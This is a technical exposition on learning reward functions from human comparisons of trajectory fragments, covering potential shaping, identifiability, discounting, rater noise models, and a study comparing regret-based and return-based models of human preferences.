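Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping, in which a designer adds rewards for progress to help an agent learn faster. The added rewards can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in slides of the same title about their paper, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around the starting point.

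A small example from the slides shows what happened. Each step along a road has a reward of −1, except the last one, into the goal, which has a reward of 100. The designer adds 3 for every step forward. A forward step now gives 2 and a backward step gives −1, so each trip forward and back gives a total of 1, and an agent that repeats it forever collects more than the reward for reaching the goal. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 at successive points along the road add the same bonus for going forward but subtract 3 for going back. A round trip then gives −2, as it did originally.

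Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. From a state s, shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions available in s keep the same order by expected return. A nearly optimal policy stays within the same margin of optimal. The ambiguity is therefore harmless for a learner with whole-trajectory comparisons, because any reward that fits the labels ranks all policies exactly as the hidden reward does.

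Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other addition to the reward may make a bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Reward Shaping* traces the first result to Porteus in 1975 and points out that the converse assumes complete transition dynamics, a condition about which transitions the environment allows.

But shaping can affect how hard the best policy is to find. In the two-route example, an agent that looks only one step ahead takes Route 2 under the original reward (2 versus 0) but Route 1 under the shaped reward (4 versus 1). Klassen explains that the ideal potential of a state is the best expected return available from it. With this potential, every state has an optimal value of zero, and the agent can find the best action from the immediate reward alone. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*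 that, for several standard algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. A learned reward contains whatever potential the fitting process produced, so it may speed up training or slow it down.

### Fragments of unequal length

Comparing fragments of every length can distinguish a shaped reward from the original even when comparing whole trajectories cannot. Skalse and colleagues prove that if raters also compare fragments that begin in any state, the labels identify the exact reward of every step that the environment allows. The proof relies on an unusual comparison between a single step and a fragment of length zero, which contains a state but no steps and so has a return of 0. The difference in return is therefore the reward of the step, which the learner can calculate from the log-odds.

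Asking a person whether a step is better than no step is odd, but comparing a one-step fragment with the same fragment extended by another step also works. The two returns differ by γ times the added step's reward, which gives the reward of every step that can follow another. If nothing can come before a step, the learner can compare it with a step whose reward it already knows.

The learner therefore needs fragments of unequal length, which current methods often don't supply. *UBP2* compares segments of one fixed length by their undiscounted sums of reward, and Hwang and colleagues also use fixed-length segments. Skalse and colleagues leave open exactly what the labels reveal when fragments have a minimum or maximum length.

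Knox and colleagues point out that comparisons between fragments of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step, like the 2 that kept the tea robot from delivering. The constant raises both returns in a pair by the same amount, with or without discounting. If every fragment is a single step and none runs past the end of the task, the comparisons determine everything about the reward except this constant.

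In a task that never ends, the constant does no harm, because adding it is a case of potential shaping. A potential of k in every state adds (γ − 1)k to each step, so at γ = 0.9, adding 2 to every step is the same as giving every state a potential of −20. If the task can end, the constant can change which behaviour is best, because the potential has to be 0 in the final state. True shaping would then add 2 to the tea robot's reward for each ordinary step and 20 for the delivery, to make up for the 2s it will no longer collect. The route through the hall would be worth 24.4 and shuttling for ever would be worth 10, so the robot would still deliver the tea. A plain constant adds only 2 to the delivery step, so the route is worth 8.2 and the robot does better by shuttling, which is still worth 10.

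Knox and colleagues show the same reversal in a grid world, where changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 makes an optimal agent avoid the goal. Adding a constant is harmless if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, because it then changes every return from that state by the same amount.

The constant only has to be large enough to turn waiting from a loss into a gain. For the tea robot at γ = 0.9, any constant above about 1.8 makes shuttling the best policy. Negative constants are dangerous when a task can end in failure. Suppose an agent can fail in one step with a return of −5 or succeed in three steps with a return of 4. Subtracting 5 from the reward at every step changes these returns to −10 and −11, so the agent will choose to fail.

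All these rewards fit the labels equally well, so the constant a learner ends up with is arbitrary. In grid worlds that end at a goal, Knox and colleagues found that learning from sums of reward failed catastrophically without countermeasures. This happened with both simulated and human labels.

The simplest remedy is to give every episode the same length. Christiano and colleagues did something similar when they removed the endings from their robot tasks and Atari games, and Knox and colleagues suspect that the hidden constant is one reason the practice is so common. But this remedy changes the task, and it is little use when the task has to be able to end.

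Knox and colleagues' remedy keeps the task's ending but changes which pairs of fragments are compared. They took a three-step fragment that reaches the end of the task on its last step, and made a copy that begins one step later. The copy reaches the end after two steps, so a dummy step with a reward of 0 is added as the third. If the original steps have rewards a, b and c, the two fragments have returns of a + b + c and b + c, so the labels reveal a. With β = 1, the rater picks the copy 73% of the time if a = −1 and 27% of the time if a = +1. Another copy begins two steps later than the original and has two dummy steps.

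Like the empty fragment in the proof, the dummy step gives the learner a known zero to measure other rewards against. This works only if the learner knows that nothing after the end counts. Knox and colleagues also added pairs in which only one fragment reaches an end. They describe the remedy as a stopgap.

### The discount factor

Skalse and colleagues assume that the learner knows the discount factor γ. Knox and colleagues point out that a learner that doesn't know γ can't infer it from one-step fragments. The first reward in a fragment has weight γ⁰ = 1, so labels on single steps don't depend on γ.

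But the best policy may depend on γ. In the two-route example, discounting makes Route 1 worth 5γ and Route 2 worth 2 + γ, so Route 1 is better if γ is above 0.5 and worse if it is below. A learner that knew all four step rewards would still need to know γ to choose between the routes. This matters in practice because, as Knox and colleagues observe, the best-known systems that fine-tune language models on human preferences treat each fragment as a single step.

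Longer fragments can help identify the rater's discount factor γ. If the learner already knows the four rewards, the log-odds for the two whole routes are 4γ − 2 when β = 1. A rater who doesn't discount picks Route 1 88% of the time, and one with γ = 0.9 picks it 83% of the time. Comparing only the whole routes would not be enough if the rewards were unknown, because different rewards could produce the same frequency.

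In practice, designers set γ themselves. Knox and colleagues suspect that the learner should discount as the rater did, but nobody can observe how the rater discounted. Research in psychology and economics has also found that people do not usually discount by a fixed factor per step. Knox and colleagues are therefore sceptical of choosing a γ below 1 when inferring rewards from human labels, though they call their guidance speculative.

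A mismatch in discounting can also let shaping change which behavior is best, because the shaping terms cancel only if the agent discounts as the rater did. Raters may judge fragments by undiscounted sums, while many deep reinforcement learning algorithms need a discount factor below the task's true one, as Knox and colleagues note. Suppose comparisons of whole routes, judged without discounting, lead to a learned reward that gives −10 and then 15 on Route 1, and 12 and then −9 on Route 2. The totals are still 5 and 3, so this reward fits the labels perfectly. But an agent trained on it with γ = 0.9 takes the wrong route, because Route 1 is then worth 3.5 and Route 2 is worth 3.9. Under the hidden reward with the same discount factor, the routes are worth 4.5 and 2.9.

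### Using the reward in a changed environment

Shaping terms cancel regardless of the transition probabilities. If the rug at the study door were removed, so that the robot always got through at the first attempt, a reward learned from whole trajectories would still rank all policies correctly. The same is true if the dining room were closed off, since this only removes known steps. The agent can even start in a new room, as long as it could reach that room before. The potential there may differ from that at the old start, but this shifts the returns of all policies equally.

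Rewards learned from demonstrations do not transfer as well. On the slippery grid of Skalse and Abate, for example, two rewards with the same average for every action fit the demonstrations equally well, but those averages can differ when the floor changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the demonstrations can have any average in the new environment. They conclude that a wide range of data sources are too ambiguous to guarantee transfer. The theorem does not cover trajectory comparisons, because raters see where each step lands.

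Shaping can cause harm if the new environment lets the task end in a new place. Suppose the learned reward gave the corridor a potential of 10, so that Route 1 gives rewards of 10 and then −5. This is harmless as long as the robot has to finish the route. If it can now end the task in the corridor, it will collect the 10 and stop there, although the hidden reward for doing so is zero.

The greater danger is a step that the agent could not take before. Suppose the house has a cellar that stayed locked throughout training. The reward for entering it could be −100 or +100 without changing any comparison of whole trajectories. Once the cellar is unlocked, the robot's behaviour depends on whatever number the reward network outputs for it. Skalse and colleagues note that if the old and new environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward in the new one mostly reflects how the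 learning algorithm fills in values it has no data for.

A fragment may begin in any state, so if raters can compare clips of a robot that starts behind the cellar's locked door, the learner can find out the rewards for steps there. The only rewards that then remain unknown are for steps that the environment made impossible, such as walking through a wall that somebody later knocks down.

With limited data, the reward for a step that appears in no comparison is as unconstrained as the reward for a step that can't be reached. This caused the problem with the rarely visited room in McKinney and colleagues' grid world.

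## A safe and a risky action: why error-free labels can reveal less

An error-free label shows only which of two returns is higher. That is enough for some purposes, but Knox and colleagues describe two small tasks in which the learner cannot identify the best action, however many error-free labels it gets.

### Two rewards with the same labels

A robot chooses once between a safe action and a risky one, and then the task ends. The safe action always gives a reward of 0. The risky action gives a reward of either r or −10 with equal chance. Its expected return is (r − 10)/2, so it is the better choice if r is above 10. For example, its expected return is 0.5 at r = 11 and −0.5 at r = 9.

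The rater sees only three possible trajectories: the win, the safe outcome and the loss. An error-free rater ranks them in that order whenever r is positive, so the labels are the same whether r is 1, 9, 11 or 1,000. A learner can therefore fit every label and still take the wrong action.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) has an example of the same thing, in which a program recommends conferences to read papers from. Application papers have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application and 20% theory papers, for an expected relevance of 6.6. Another has 20% application and 80% benchmark papers, for 5.6. If application papers had a relevance of 6 instead of 8, the order of the three categories would be the same, but the conferences' expected relevance would be 5.0 and 5.2, so the second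 would be the better recommendation.

Error-free labels can also fail to show which action is better in a deterministic task. In the other task from Knox and colleagues, a robot can give up at once or take a longer route to the end, and the rater compares fragments of one step each. Suppose giving up has a reward of −10 and the longer route takes two steps. If each of those steps has a reward of −4, the route totals −8 and the robot should take it. If each has a reward of −6, the route totals −12 and the robot should give up. In both cases the rater prefers every other step to giving up and rates the other steps as equal, so the labels are the same.

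Two-step fragments would settle this case, because the rater could then compare the whole route with giving up. But a three-step route has the same problem. At −3 per step the route totals −9, which is better than the −10 for giving up, and at −4 per step it totals −12, which is worse. Any two of its steps total −6 or −8, both better than −10, so two-step fragments can't distinguish the two cases. Knox and colleagues describe how to build such a task for any fixed fragment length.

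In both tasks, the rater can't compare the robot's actual options. In the task with the risky action, the robot chooses between a gamble and a certain outcome, but the rater sees only how the gamble turned out. In the task with the long route, the robot chooses between complete routes, but the rater sees only pieces of them. If every action had a certain outcome and the rater compared complete trajectories from the same start, the order of the trajectories would be enough, because the robot could follow the highest-ranked one.

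To pick the best answer from a list, a learner needs only the order of the answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a model in which each answer has an independent Gaussian reward. Comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 labels. If the labels are error-free, the learner can pick the best answer, which is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If they come from a Bradley–Terry rater, the learner picks the answer that won the most comparisons, and its expected shortfall from the best answer shrinks to zero as the list grows. Both kinds of label follow the same scaling law, in which the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels, up to a cap on how far the policy may move from its starting point. Going from 100 to 1,000 answers takes about a hundred times as many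 labels but raises the gain only from about 2.5 to about 3.2 standard deviations. The law also fitted well when Aouad and colleagues trained small language models on noisy and noise-free labels from a much larger model.

### What the order determines

How much an error-free order of fragments reveals about the reward depends on the environment, but Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds for fragments of every length. In every environment, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number or changing the rewards of impossible steps leaves the order unchanged. Among possible steps, any change that preserves the order must keep single-step rewards in the same order and zero rewards at zero. The rater would notice a swap between two steps by comparing them directly, and a change to or from a zero reward by comparing the step with a fragment of length zero, whose return is zero.

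Some environments reach each of these bounds. In one, a robot stays in a single state and has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives a return of 1 + γ, the same as taking the second action once, so the rater reports a tie. Any change to the ratio of the two rewards would break the tie, so the error-free order determines the rewards up to scale. At the other extreme, a task has a single rewarding step, after which every reward is zero. The reward for that step could be any positive number without changing the order of the fragments.

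The task with the risky action has the same weakness because it ends after one step. If the robot could choose twice in a row, the rater could compare a fragment containing a win and a loss with one containing two safe steps. Without discounting, the two returns would be r − 10 and 0, so one error-free label would show which action is better.

For complete trajectories, Skalse and colleagues prove that the error-free order stays the same under positive scaling, potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and any change to unreachable steps. None of these changes affects which policy is best. But other changes also preserve the order. For example, the risky action's win can drop from 11 to 9 without changing the order. Scaling and shaping can't produce this change, because they can only multiply all returns by a positive number and shift them by a constant. If they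 leave the safe outcome at 0 and the loss at −10, they must also leave the win at 11.

Skalse and colleagues leave open exactly which changes preserve the order of complete trajectories. For example, they do not know whether scaling is the only order-keeping, zero-keeping change that preserves that order in any environment at all. They also note that a full answer may require kinds of change that nobody has defined yet.

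Error-free comparisons reveal more about the reward if raters judge a fragment by its return plus the value of the state where it ends, as *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes. One of the paper's lemmas shows that these comparisons then determine the reward up to a positive scale and an added constant. However, the reward there depends only on the state and action, so the win and the loss could not have different rewards.

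### What mistakes add

With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry rater reveals everything an error-free rater does, because they pick the better option more than half the time. Their error rates also reveal how much better that option is.

If β = 1 and r = 11, the rater prefers the safe outcome to the win about once in 59,900 comparisons. If r = 9, this happens about once in 8,100. The two rewards no longer produce the same data, but telling them apart takes tens of thousands of labels. They are easier to tell apart with a much noisier rater. With β = 0.1, the rater prefers the win to the safe outcome 75.0% of the time if r = 11 and 71.1% if r = 9.

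The learner can choose the right action here without knowing β. The risky action is better exactly when the win is further above the safe outcome than the loss is below it. With β = 0.1, the rater prefers the safe outcome to the loss 73.1% of the time, which lies between 71.1% and 75.0%. The learner only has to check whether the rater makes more mistakes comparing the win with the safe outcome or the safe outcome with the loss, provided that β is the same for both pairs.

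The rater's mistakes also help the robot that can give up, but only if the rater sees a dummy step with a reward of zero, which reveals any constant added to every step. With β = 1 and ordinary steps that have a reward of −4, the rater wrongly prefers an ordinary step to the dummy 1.8% of the time and wrongly prefers giving up to an ordinary step 0.25% of the time. If ordinary steps have a reward of −6, the two error rates swap.

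### How much one label tells about a difference

There is a simple formula for how much noise is ideal. The calculation assumes that the learner knows β and wants to estimate the difference Δ between two returns. Let p be the probability that the rater picks the better option, so that its log-odds are βΔ, and let y be 1 if they pick it and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the label's probability is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). When Δ increases slightly, p increases at the rate βp(1 − p), so the derivative of this logarithm with respect to Δ is β(y − p). The average square of that derivative is called the Fisher information. Since the variance of y is p(1 − p), it comes to

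I = β²p(1 − p).

With n labels, the standard error of the estimated difference is roughly 1/√(nI), so doubling I, the information per label, halves the number of labels needed to reach a given standard error.

As a rater gets sharper, the factor β² grows because their choices respond more strongly to a change in Δ, but p(1 − p) shrinks because they give nearly the same answer every time. For a fixed Δ, the information is highest where βΔ · tanh(βΔ/2) = 2, or βΔ ≈ 2.4. The rater then picks the better option about 92% of the time.

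The table shows what this means for a difference of 10, about the distance from the safe outcome to the win. The last column gives the number of labels needed to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5.

| Sharpness β | Better option picked | Information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 55.0% | 0.00010 | 40,400 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 0.00197 | 2,030 |
| 0.24 | 91.7% | 0.00439 | 910 |
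| 0.5 | 99.3% | 0.00166 | 2,410 |
| 1 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 88,100 |

No single rater is ideal for every pair, because the best β is 0.24 for a difference of 10 and 2.4 for a difference of 1. A sharp rater can do as well as the ideal one if the task has intermediate outcomes. With β = 1, the learner could split the difference of 10 into four comparisons with gaps of 2.5 each, which would reduce the labels needed from 88,100 to about 910 in total. The task with the risky action has no intermediate outcomes, so the learner would have to find a noisier rater there.

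Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, use this effect to choose which rater to ask. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and knows each rater's β. Before each question, it calculates which rater's answer would improve its estimate most on average. This is often one of the less reliable raters. They prove that the estimate converges to the true reward as long as every β is positive and finite. They also warn against the common practice of choosing questions to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. More reliable raters rule out more, but the remaining rewards are not necessarily closer to the truth.

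Freedman and colleagues think it is unrealistic to assume that β is known, and they estimate it from preference data. If β stays unknown, the labels determine the differences only up to a common scale.

### Mistakes of the wrong kind

Knox and colleagues call this reliance on noise "an undesirable crutch". Researchers usually include noise in the model to allow for human error, and it would be odd if a method stopped working once raters became more careful. Skalse and colleagues also stress that their results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, if mistakes randomly flipped a fixed share of all labels, the rater would be wrong equally often at r = 11 and r = 9, and the frequencies would not reveal anything about size.

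Mistakes can mislead the learner even if they become rarer as the difference grows. If the risky action wins only one time in five, it is better than the safe action only when r is above 40, so the learner has to find out whether the win is more than four times as far from the safe outcome as the loss is. A Bradley–Terry learner estimates this ratio by dividing the log-odds of one pair by those of the other. Suppose r is 38, so the safe action is better. Suppose also that the rater follows Thurstone's model, with Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 20 on each difference. This rater prefers the win to the safe outcome 97.1% of the time, and the safe outcome to the loss 69.1% of the time. The log-odds are 3.52 and 0.81, a ratio of about 4.4. The learner concludes that r is about 44 and takes the risky action, and more labels would only make it more confident in this wrong estimate.

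If the chances had been equal, the same learner would have reached the right answer without the exact noise formula, because it only had to determine which difference was larger. It can do that with any noise that makes smaller differences harder to judge. The learner needs the exact formula when it has to work out how many times larger one difference is than another.

Another reason to study error-free labels, according to Knox and colleagues, is that they help explain what happens when noise is low. The table supports this. With β = 1 and a difference of 10, a dataset of a few thousand labels would probably contain no mistakes on that pair, so the learner would be in the same position as with an error-free rater.

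### Asking about gambles

The learner can get the relative sizes of differences in return from an error-free rater by asking the rater to compare lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories, instead of single outcomes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the rater always prefers the lottery with the higher expected return, these preferences determine the reward up to positive scaling, potential shaping with equal potentials at the starting states, and changes to unreachable steps. The learner can therefore rank all policies correctly in that environment, even when actions have uncertain outcomes.

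The proof builds on von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that if a person's choices between lotteries follow expected utility, those choices determine the utilities of the outcomes up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Skalse and colleagues then show that scaling and shifting all returns corresponds exactly to the changes in their list.

For the risky action, one label is enough. The rater chooses between the safe outcome and an even chance of the win or the loss, and picks the gamble if r is above 10. To find r itself, the learner can vary the probability q of winning until the rater finds the gamble exactly as good as the safe outcome. If the loss counts as −10 and the safe outcome as 0, then

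r = 10(1 − q)/q.

The rater would be indifferent at q ≈ 0.476 if r = 11 and at q ≈ 0.526 if r = 9. Each label can halve the range in which that value of q must lie. Ten labels would narrow it to within about 0.001, which determines r to within about 0.04 when r is near 11. The best noisy rater in the table needs 910 labels for a much rougher estimate. However, the person has to understand the stated probabilities and weigh them correctly, which is harder than watching two clips.

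Raters could also state directly how strongly they prefer the better option, for example as the amount they would pay to get it, as in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025).

A rater who judged the decision rather than its outcome would be comparing lotteries without being asked to. Knox and colleagues point out that a rater who judges by regret would rank both the win and the loss above the safe outcome if r = 11, and both below it if r = 9. Error-free labels on ordinary clips would then be enough to identify the best action.

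### Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum

The learner can also infer sizes by assuming a form for the reward. Suppose a delivery robot's return is a weighted sum of two features, adding a for each parcel delivered and subtracting b for each vase broken, where a and b are unknown positive numbers. If an error-free rater prefers delivering three parcels and breaking one vase to doing nothing, then 3a is greater than b. If they prefer doing nothing to delivering two parcels and breaking one vase, then 2a is less than b. Together, these labels show that b is between 2a and 3a. Next, the learner could ask the rater to compare delivering five parcels and breaking two vases with doing nothing, which would show whether b is above or below 2.5a.

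In general, let w be the vector of weights and Φ(A) the vector of feature totals for trajectory A, so that the return is w · Φ(A). If the rater prefers A to B, then

w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0.

The weights that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a plane through the origin, so each error-free label rules out half of the space of weights. The weights that satisfy every label form a cone, which becomes narrower as the learner compares more varied trajectories. The labels never determine the length of w, which affects only the scale of the reward.

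If the learner can choose its questions freely, learning from error-free labels can be much faster than counting a noisy rater's mistakes. With two features, each well-chosen error-free label halves the remaining range. The standard error from noisy labels on a fixed pair falls with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many.

The assumption alone does not help with the robot that has the risky action. If the win and the loss are separate features that never occur together, the learner can infer from the labels only that one has a positive weight and the other a negative one. To learn more, it needs a trajectory that includes both, such as the one with the parcels and the broken vase, but in practice it may not have one.

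EARS, the method in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, avoids this difficulty by inventing trajectories. Language models write a small set of features for a task and estimate the range of each. For pandemic rules, the features might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. EARS then draws random feature totals from those ranges and treats each draw as a trajectory, whether or not it could happen. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, so the rater only has to weigh one feature against another.

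When labels are error-free, EARS chooses each question using the weights that are still possible. For every candidate pair, it computes the lowest and highest difference in return that these weights allow. If both have the same sign, the earlier labels already imply the answer. For example, if the difference must lie between 1 and 10,000, all the remaining weights give the same trajectory a higher return, so the question would add no information. Among the pairs whose lowest and highest differences have different signs, EARS asks about the one with the widest range. A linear program, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, then finds weights that satisfy all the labels, though other weights might satisfy them too.

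The experiments used simulators for pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, each with two hidden rewards. The experimenters scored each learned reward by how well its ranking of 500 real trajectories agreed with the hidden reward's ranking, with 1 for perfect agreement. On one of the traffic rewards, 1,000 error-free labels and 2,000 Bradley–Terry labels each gave a score of 0.90. This is weak evidence that error-free labels are more efficient, because the program also chose its questions differently for the two kinds of label.

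The scores depended heavily on the choice of features. For insulin dosing with 2,000 Bradley–Terry labels, the scores on the two rewards were 0.74 and 0.71 with the designed features, but only 0.44 and 0.07 with the simulator's raw measurements. There were many more raw measurements than designed features, and most were irrelevant to the objective, so the program wasted questions on them.

Learning by cutting away half-spaces is also fragile, because a single wrong label permanently rules out the true weights. After later labels, there may be no weights left that satisfy every label. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* proposes the error-free assumption mainly for labels from a language model, and takes the majority of three answers for each pair. Nobody has tested the method with human raters, who might find it hard to judge trajectories that could never happen.

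## The delivery-van study: whether people compare rewards or decisions

Most of the results so far assume that raters compare returns, with or without errors. Knox and colleagues doubt that people do this. A return includes only the rewards collected during a fragment, not how good the situation was at the start or what the agent can still achieve afterwards. They propose that raters compare regret instead, and tested the idea by asking people to judge short clips of a delivery van.

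### Scoring a fragment by its decisions

Let V(s) be the highest expected return available from state s. If every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a fragment A is

regret(A) = V(first state) − [G(A) + V(last state)].

The bracket is the best total the agent can still reach after the fragment, so regret is the return that its decisions lost. Suppose the rug at the study door is gone and the tea robot is in the living room, where the best available return is 5. A step into the hall, towards the study, has a reward of −1, and the best return available from there is 6, so its regret is 5 − (−1 + 6) = 0. A step back into the dining room also has a reward of −1, but the best return available from there is only 4, so its regret is 2. The two steps have the same return, so a rater who compares returns would pick either with equal probability, while a rater who compares regret prefers the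 step into the hall.

The rest of the Bradley–Terry model stays the same. The log-odds of preferring A to B are now β × (regret(B) − regret(A)), so with β = 1 the rater picks the step into the hall 88% of the time.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −100 for a crash and −5 for a scrape. The first clip starts with the car safe and ends when a crash can no longer be avoided, so its return is 0 and its regret is 100. The second starts when a scrape is already the best possible outcome and ends with the car safe, so its return is −5 and its regret is 0. A rater who compares returns would prefer the first clip, even though the car is about to crash.

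The two models agree when outcomes are certain and both fragments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. V(first state) is then the same for both fragments and V(last state) is 0, so only the difference in returns remains.

When outcomes are uncertain, the formula above mixes decisions with luck. With the rug back in place, the best expected return from the hall is about 5.89. If the robot tries the study door and catches on the rug, it loses 1 and is still in the hall, so the formula gives a regret of 1 for a move that was the right one. Knox and colleagues therefore replace what happened at each step with what the robot could expect. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The regret of a fragment is then the sum over its steps of

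V(s) − Q(s, a).

Trying the door is the best action in the hall, so Q equals V and the regret is 0 whether or not the robot catches on the rug.

### What regret comparisons identify

Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of regret comparisons identifies the set of optimal policies, even if the rater never makes a mistake. The proof assumes only that the rater picks the fragment with lower regret more than half the time, and picks either one equally often if the regrets are equal.

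A fragment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal, and positive regret otherwise. The labels therefore identify the optimal fragments, which are exactly the ones that no other fragment beats. An action is optimal in a state exactly when it occurs there in one of these fragments, so together they determine every optimal policy. Any reward that reproduces the labels ranks the same fragments highest, so it has the same optimal policies as the hidden reward.

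Regret comparisons avoid the failures of return comparisons described in earlier sections. A constant added to every step changes the labels whenever it changes which actions are best, and the rater's discount factor affects regret even in one-step fragments. In tasks with chance outcomes, however, the result depends on raters ignoring luck. If they use the first formula, which includes luck, even error-free labels again fail to show whether the risky action is better than the safe one.

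Identifying the optimal policies is also a weaker result than identifying the reward. Suppose a task consists of one choice among three actions with returns of 10, 6 and 4, so the regrets are 0, 4 and 6. If the worst return were −100, the regrets would be 0, 4 and 110, but an error-free rater would give the same labels. A policy that picks the best and worst actions equally often has a value of 7 in the first case and −45 in the second, while always picking the middle action has a value of 6 in both. The labels therefore can't show which of these two policies is better, which matters if training stops before reaching an optimal policy.

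A rater who makes Bradley–Terry errors reveals more, because the frequencies of their choices give the sizes of the regrets. With these and a known discount factor, the learner can rank all policies in the same environment, but it still can't determine the reward of each outcome. If the risky action wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chance, its regret depends on those rewards only through their average, 0.5, so a win of 101 and a loss of 100 would produce the same labels. If the chance of winning later fell to one in five, the risky action would be worth −5.8 in the first case and −59.8 in the second, and the learner could not tell from the old labels which case it was in.

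The regret model also assumes that the rater can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes less realistic the less the rater knows about the task. Someone who can't play chess can count captured pieces but can't tell how much a move has damaged a position.

### Fifty people judge a van

In the study, a van moves one cell at a time through a 10 × 10 grid of streets. Each move has a reward of −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. Some cells also contain a coin, which adds 1, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either ends the task. Knox and colleagues designed the grid so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is hard to work out from most cells. This makes it a fairly demanding test of the regret model.

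The experimenters recruited subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and taught them the reward in dollars. The subjects read instructions and drove the van through practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then drove it twice on the real map. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, mostly three moves long. They could choose either clip, call the two the same, or answer "can't tell", which the experimenters discarded.

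Of 143 subjects, 58 scored too low on a test of the rules, and another 35 at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. Knox and colleagues removed both groups, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The results therefore describe attentive raters who knew the reward, and such raters are probably less common in ordinary data collection.

To compare the two models, the experimenters gave each the true reward and fitted only its scale. They then measured the average cross-entropy loss on labels held out from the fitting:

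| Prediction | Loss on held-out labels |
|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Return model | 0.62 |
| Regret model | 0.57 |
| Start value, return and end value, each with a fitted weight | 0.55 |

The regret model does better, but neither predicts individual labels well. A loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving the rater's actual choice a probability of about 0.57 every time, and a loss of 0.62 to a probability of about 0.54. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because a tie has a loss of at least 0.69 under any model. Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs of clips on which the two models disagree, so the gap between them would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample.

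In the last row of the table, the fitted weights are 0.94 for the end value and −0.53 for the start value, relative to a weight of 1 for the return. Under the return model both would be 0, and under the regret model they would be 1 and −1. The subjects thus gave nearly full weight to where a clip left the van, but only about half weight to how good its starting position had been. Adding a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, did not improve any of the models.

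Every move on the grid had only one possible outcome, so the two versions of regret were identical. The labels show that people consider what a clip leads to, but they therefore can't show whether people penalize a good decision that turns out badly by chance.

### Policies trained under each model

Fitting a reward with the regret model is harder than with the return model. V and Q depend on the reward, which changes with every update, so an exact method would have to solve the task again each time. Knox and colleagues instead calculated in advance how much of each feature, such as coins or brick road, each policy in a varied collection would encounter. For any candidate reward, they used the best of these policies as an approximation of the optimal one. They left out any policy that was optimal for the hidden reward, so that the collection would not reveal that reward.

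They first tested both models on simulated labels in 100 random grids. Each model learned from labels that followed its own assumption. A policy counted as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9, on a scale where moving at random scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1. With 30 labels per grid, the regret model produced near-optimal policies in 83 grids and the return model in 73. With 3,000 labels per grid, these rose to 96 and 91. Because no people were involved, the results show only how informative each kind of label is.

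With the human labels from the van task, the regret model also needed less data. It reached near-optimal performance more often than the other model when given about 18 to 90 labels. Both models always reached it with about 180 labels or more, although the regret model's policies usually scored slightly higher.

The return model did this well only because the experimenters had collected extra data for it. On the first 1,437 labels, it scored −12.7, far worse than driving at random, while the regret model scored 0.999. The extra data included the pairs described earlier in which one clip ends before the other. These pairs determine the constant that equal-length comparisons cannot determine. Removing only these pairs from the full dataset brought the score back down to −12.7.

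The collapse is poor evidence about how people judge clips, because it would have happened even if the subjects had compared returns perfectly. The losses on held-out labels are better evidence, because both models used the true reward in that comparison.

### When the learner mistakes regret for reward

Christiano and colleagues' robots and Atari players learned so well from a method that assumes people compare returns, which is puzzling if people compare regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation.

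Both models add up one number per step for each segment and put the difference between the two sums into the same formula. In the return model, the number is the reward. In the regret model, it is the optimal advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the negative of the regret. A program that fits step numbers to regret-based labels therefore learns the optimal advantage, even if its designers call those numbers rewards.

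Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any discount factor. In every state the best action has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so the highest possible return is 0, and an agent gets it only by always acting optimally. For the tea robot without the rug, each step along the best route has an advantage of 0, and turning back from the hall has an advantage of −2. The advantage is the hidden reward shaped with V, the ideal potential discussed earlier, and averaged over the possible next states. In simulations, a standard algorithm learned faster from the advantage than from the hidden reward, even when the advantage was only an estimate.

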